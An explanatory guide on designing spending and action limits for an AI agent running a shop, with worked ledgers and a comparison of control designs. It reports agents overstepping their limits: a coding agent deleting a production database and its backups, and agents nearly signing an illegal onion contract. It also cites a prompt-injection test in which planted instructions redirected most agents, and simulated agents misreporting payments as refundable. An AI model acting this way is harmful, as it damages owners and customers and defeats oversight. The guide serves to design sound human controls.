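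Every way the agent can give money away has to count toward the same total. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's offices, and Anthropic later added a second AI agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. In the invented shop, a $40 store credit therefore counts as $40 on the day the agent issues it.

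### The month in the ledger

For nine days the agent spends $800 a day. On day 10 a faulty batch of kettles leaves it with $2,500 of refunds and replacements to pay for. It can spend $1,800 on its own authority. The reviewer checks the remaining $700 against customers' receipts and the supplier's invoice, and grants it from the reserve.

That evening the agent asks to sign a packaging contract at $150 a day for the remaining 20 days. The $3,000 total is above the daily hard limit, so the reviewer has to approve it. The software then charges the whole amount to the main budget at once, as it does with any standing commitment.

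| Day | Event | Charged to main budget | Left in main budget | Left in reserve | Next day's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $27,000 | $3,000 | $900 |
| 1–9 | $800 a day | $7,200 | $19,800 | $3,000 | $943 |
| 10 | $2,500 for the faulty kettles | $1,800 | $18,000 | $2,300 | $900 |
| 10, evening | Packaging contract | $3,000 | $15,000 | $2,300 | $750 |
| 11–30 | $650 a day | $13,000 | $2,000 | $2,300 | |

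The agent used to spend $150 a day on packaging, so the contract lowers the amount it needs each day from $800 to $650, and a daily allowance of $750 is enough. The month costs $25,700 in total.

If the software had ignored the contract until the supplier sent a single bill on day 30, the daily allowance would have stayed at $900. An agent that spent the full allowance every day would have brought the month's total to $30,700, which is over the cap even after using the whole reserve.

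The software also has to check the allowance at the moment of payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates over server hardware for several days. Its limit drops from $20,000 to $10,000 during the talks, but the agent checked it only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

The ledger needs two entries for each card payment, the amount the software approved and the final charge, because the two can differ. Stripe warns that tips and fees posted later can push spending over a limit, and its guide for agents describes a purchase authorised at $75 and settled at $92. The ledger in *CADAQUES* (2026), a framework for automated discovery, records both the declared and the settled cost of each transaction. The difference shows how far off the estimates were, which helps in setting the reserve.

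The card's own daily limit may not match the shop's day either. Stripe resets daily limits at midnight UTC, which is 4 or 5 p.m. in California, so an agent there could use up two days' limits in one afternoon.

### Three designs compared

In the comparison, the same month also includes a fault. Early on day 15, the agent starts paying refunds on orders that never existed, and nobody looks at the account until the next morning.

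| | Fixed limit of $900 a day | $30,000 cap alone | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs of $2,500 on day 10 | Pays $900, refuses $1,600 | Pays $2,500 | Pays $2,500, including $700 from the reserve |
| Requests to a reviewer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Month's total without the fault | $24,100 | $25,700 | $25,700 |
| Most the fault can cost by the next morning | $900 | $17,100 | $1,800 |

The total is lower under the fixed limit because the agent refuses work the shop needed, so the difference is not a saving. The agent could make up the $1,600 from its spare $100 each day, but that would take until day 26, and some customers would wait more than two weeks for a refund.

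The cap alone does as well as the combined design when there is no fault, and it needs no reviewer. But with only the cap in place, the fault could cost the shop all the money it had left on day 15. The shop would still owe $2,400 on the packaging contract, for a total of $32,400, and would have no money for supplies in the second half of the month.

Under the combined design, the fault leaves $10,600 for the last 15 days, or about $707 a day, which is still above the $650 the agent needs. But if nobody reacted to the alerts, the agent could spend $1,800 every day and empty the main budget within a week. The combined design therefore suits an owner who checks the account about once a day. An owner who checks it every hour would gain less from the daily limit.

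### A second copy of the agent

If the owner starts a second copy of the agent with its own $900 counter, the two can spend $54,000 over the month. Two copies with separate $30,000 caps could spend $60,000, as could two copies that each run the combined design separately. With multiple copies, each of the three designs works only if the copies share one ledger.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the problem on a larger scale. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company that was willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. A price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at the same time. Every order passed its own check, but the money the company could not recover averaged 2.4 times the $250,000 limit. The total stayed within the limit with ten agents but reached 48 times the limit with a thousand.

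A shared ledger that reserved money before each purchase kept the fifty agents within the limit in all 300 runs, by letting through only 14% of the rush. The simulated agents followed fixed probabilities, so these figures don't predict what real agents would do. There is some evidence that real agents act alike, though. In logs from AgentDojo, a public security test, a single planted instruction led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, even though they were working on different tasks.

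In the invented shop, each purchase must fit within both the $1,800 daily limit and what remains of the main budget. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, handles this by reserving the purchase amount in the daily, weekly and monthly budgets in a single step. A shared card limit is less exact, because Stripe may take up to 30 seconds to add a purchase to its running total.

### Harm that costs almost nothing

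A spending limit does not restrict actions that cost nothing, and some of the worst things an agent can do cost nothing. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). No daily spending limit would have blocked the deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting company's system let one call erase both the data and the backups without confirmation.

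Cheap purchases can cause trouble too. The agents in Anthropic's office shop were ready to sign a $260 contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An agent can also affect someone's job with a decision that only reduces the wage bill. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that runs a San Francisco shop with $100,000 and a company card. The agent recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

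A separate limit for such actions can start from how reversible they are. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests a default rule for each. The examples in the middle column are for the invented shop.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Check the stock list | Act freely |
| Restorable | Edit the stock list after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
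| Compensable | Place an order that the shop can cancel for a known fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Remove an employee's access to the till system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Send a customer's address to a supplier | Never without a person's authorisation |

Applied strictly, these rules would stop the agent from doing its job. An ordinary email to a customer counts as irreversible, because it can't be taken back once the customer has read it. If the owner had to approve every email, they would soon do so out of habit. The owner could instead authorise a fixed number of standard messages in advance, for example to 40 customers a day and 600 over the month. The software should count recipients rather than emails, since one email can go to thousands of people. Unused messages should not carry over.

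The limit on the most harmful actions should be zero. The agent should have no login that can delete sales records or backups, and a person should decide on dismissals and on any kind of contract the shop hasn't signed before. The agent should also leave irreversible steps until late in a task, when a change of plan is less likely, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) recommends. For example, it would confirm that replacement kettles are in stock before telling customers that they are on the way.

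Sorting actions into classes takes judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI assistant's help, the ratings matched the draft classes for only 75 of them, and most of the others were rated harder to undo than the draft classes implied. Restoring a saved copy can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased any changes that someone else had made since the copy was saved. An owner who is unsure about an action should put it in the stricter class.

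Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would instead count each action against the limit by the loss likely to remain after every attempt at recovery. In their simulation, this let agents do 1.8 times as much business as a cap based on full prices. But when dishonest agents passed off final payments as refundable, 77% of runs exceeded the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also accept that lost data and damaged reputations may not convert into dollars, and suggest separate budgets for them. A small shop can use simple counts for these budgets.

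### Testing the design

The owner can try out all three designs on the shop's past records before the agent spends any money.

1. **Replay past logs.** A person marks which of the last few months' purchases and refunds were useful, and the software runs each design over the same records. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 logged runs and found that their rules would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run. They caution that a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next, so a replay is better for comparing designs than for predicting an agent's behavior.

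2. **Add a surge.** With three $2,500 days in a row from day 10 and no packaging contract, the combined design still leaves $800 a day and $900 in the reserve. A fourth such day would raise the month's needs to $30,800, which no design can fit under the cap. The surge should include large orders split into small ones. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, limits on each order let through all of a $1.5 million transfer that an attacker had split up, while the shared ledger let through $459,000.

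3. **Add a copied agent.** Both copies request a purchase at the same moment, when the budget can cover only one. *Provable Authority* (2026) uses the example of two $4,000 requests arriving together with $5,000 left for the month. If both pass, the copies are not really sharing a ledger.

4. **Add a delayed bill.** Some charges arrive two days late and higher than expected, and one arrives after day 30. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a safeguard that halted all purchases once observed losses reached the limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When the information arrived as late as the whole surge lasted, they reached 2.2 times.

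For every test, the owner records total use, including bills that arrive after the month ends, as well as refused useful work and exceptions granted. Without the record of refused work, a saving is hard to judge. In tests of *APEX* (2026), another payment system for agents, spending limits reduced total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper treats the blocked requests as the limits working as intended, but whether the saving was worthwhile depends on how many of those requests were useful.

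The owner should record refused requests for exceptions as well as granted ones. The AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It ran on the same underlying model as the AI shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. If a reviewer grants nearly every request, the daily limit may be too tight or the reviewer may not be checking. Adding a few unjustified requests to the test would help the owner tell which.

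The owner should reject any design that exceeds $30,000 in any of the tests. Among the rest, the owner should prefer the one that blocks the smallest amount of useful work without producing more exceptions than a reviewer can properly examine. Running the agent live for a week under a $7,000 cap would then show how it reacts when the software refuses a purchase.
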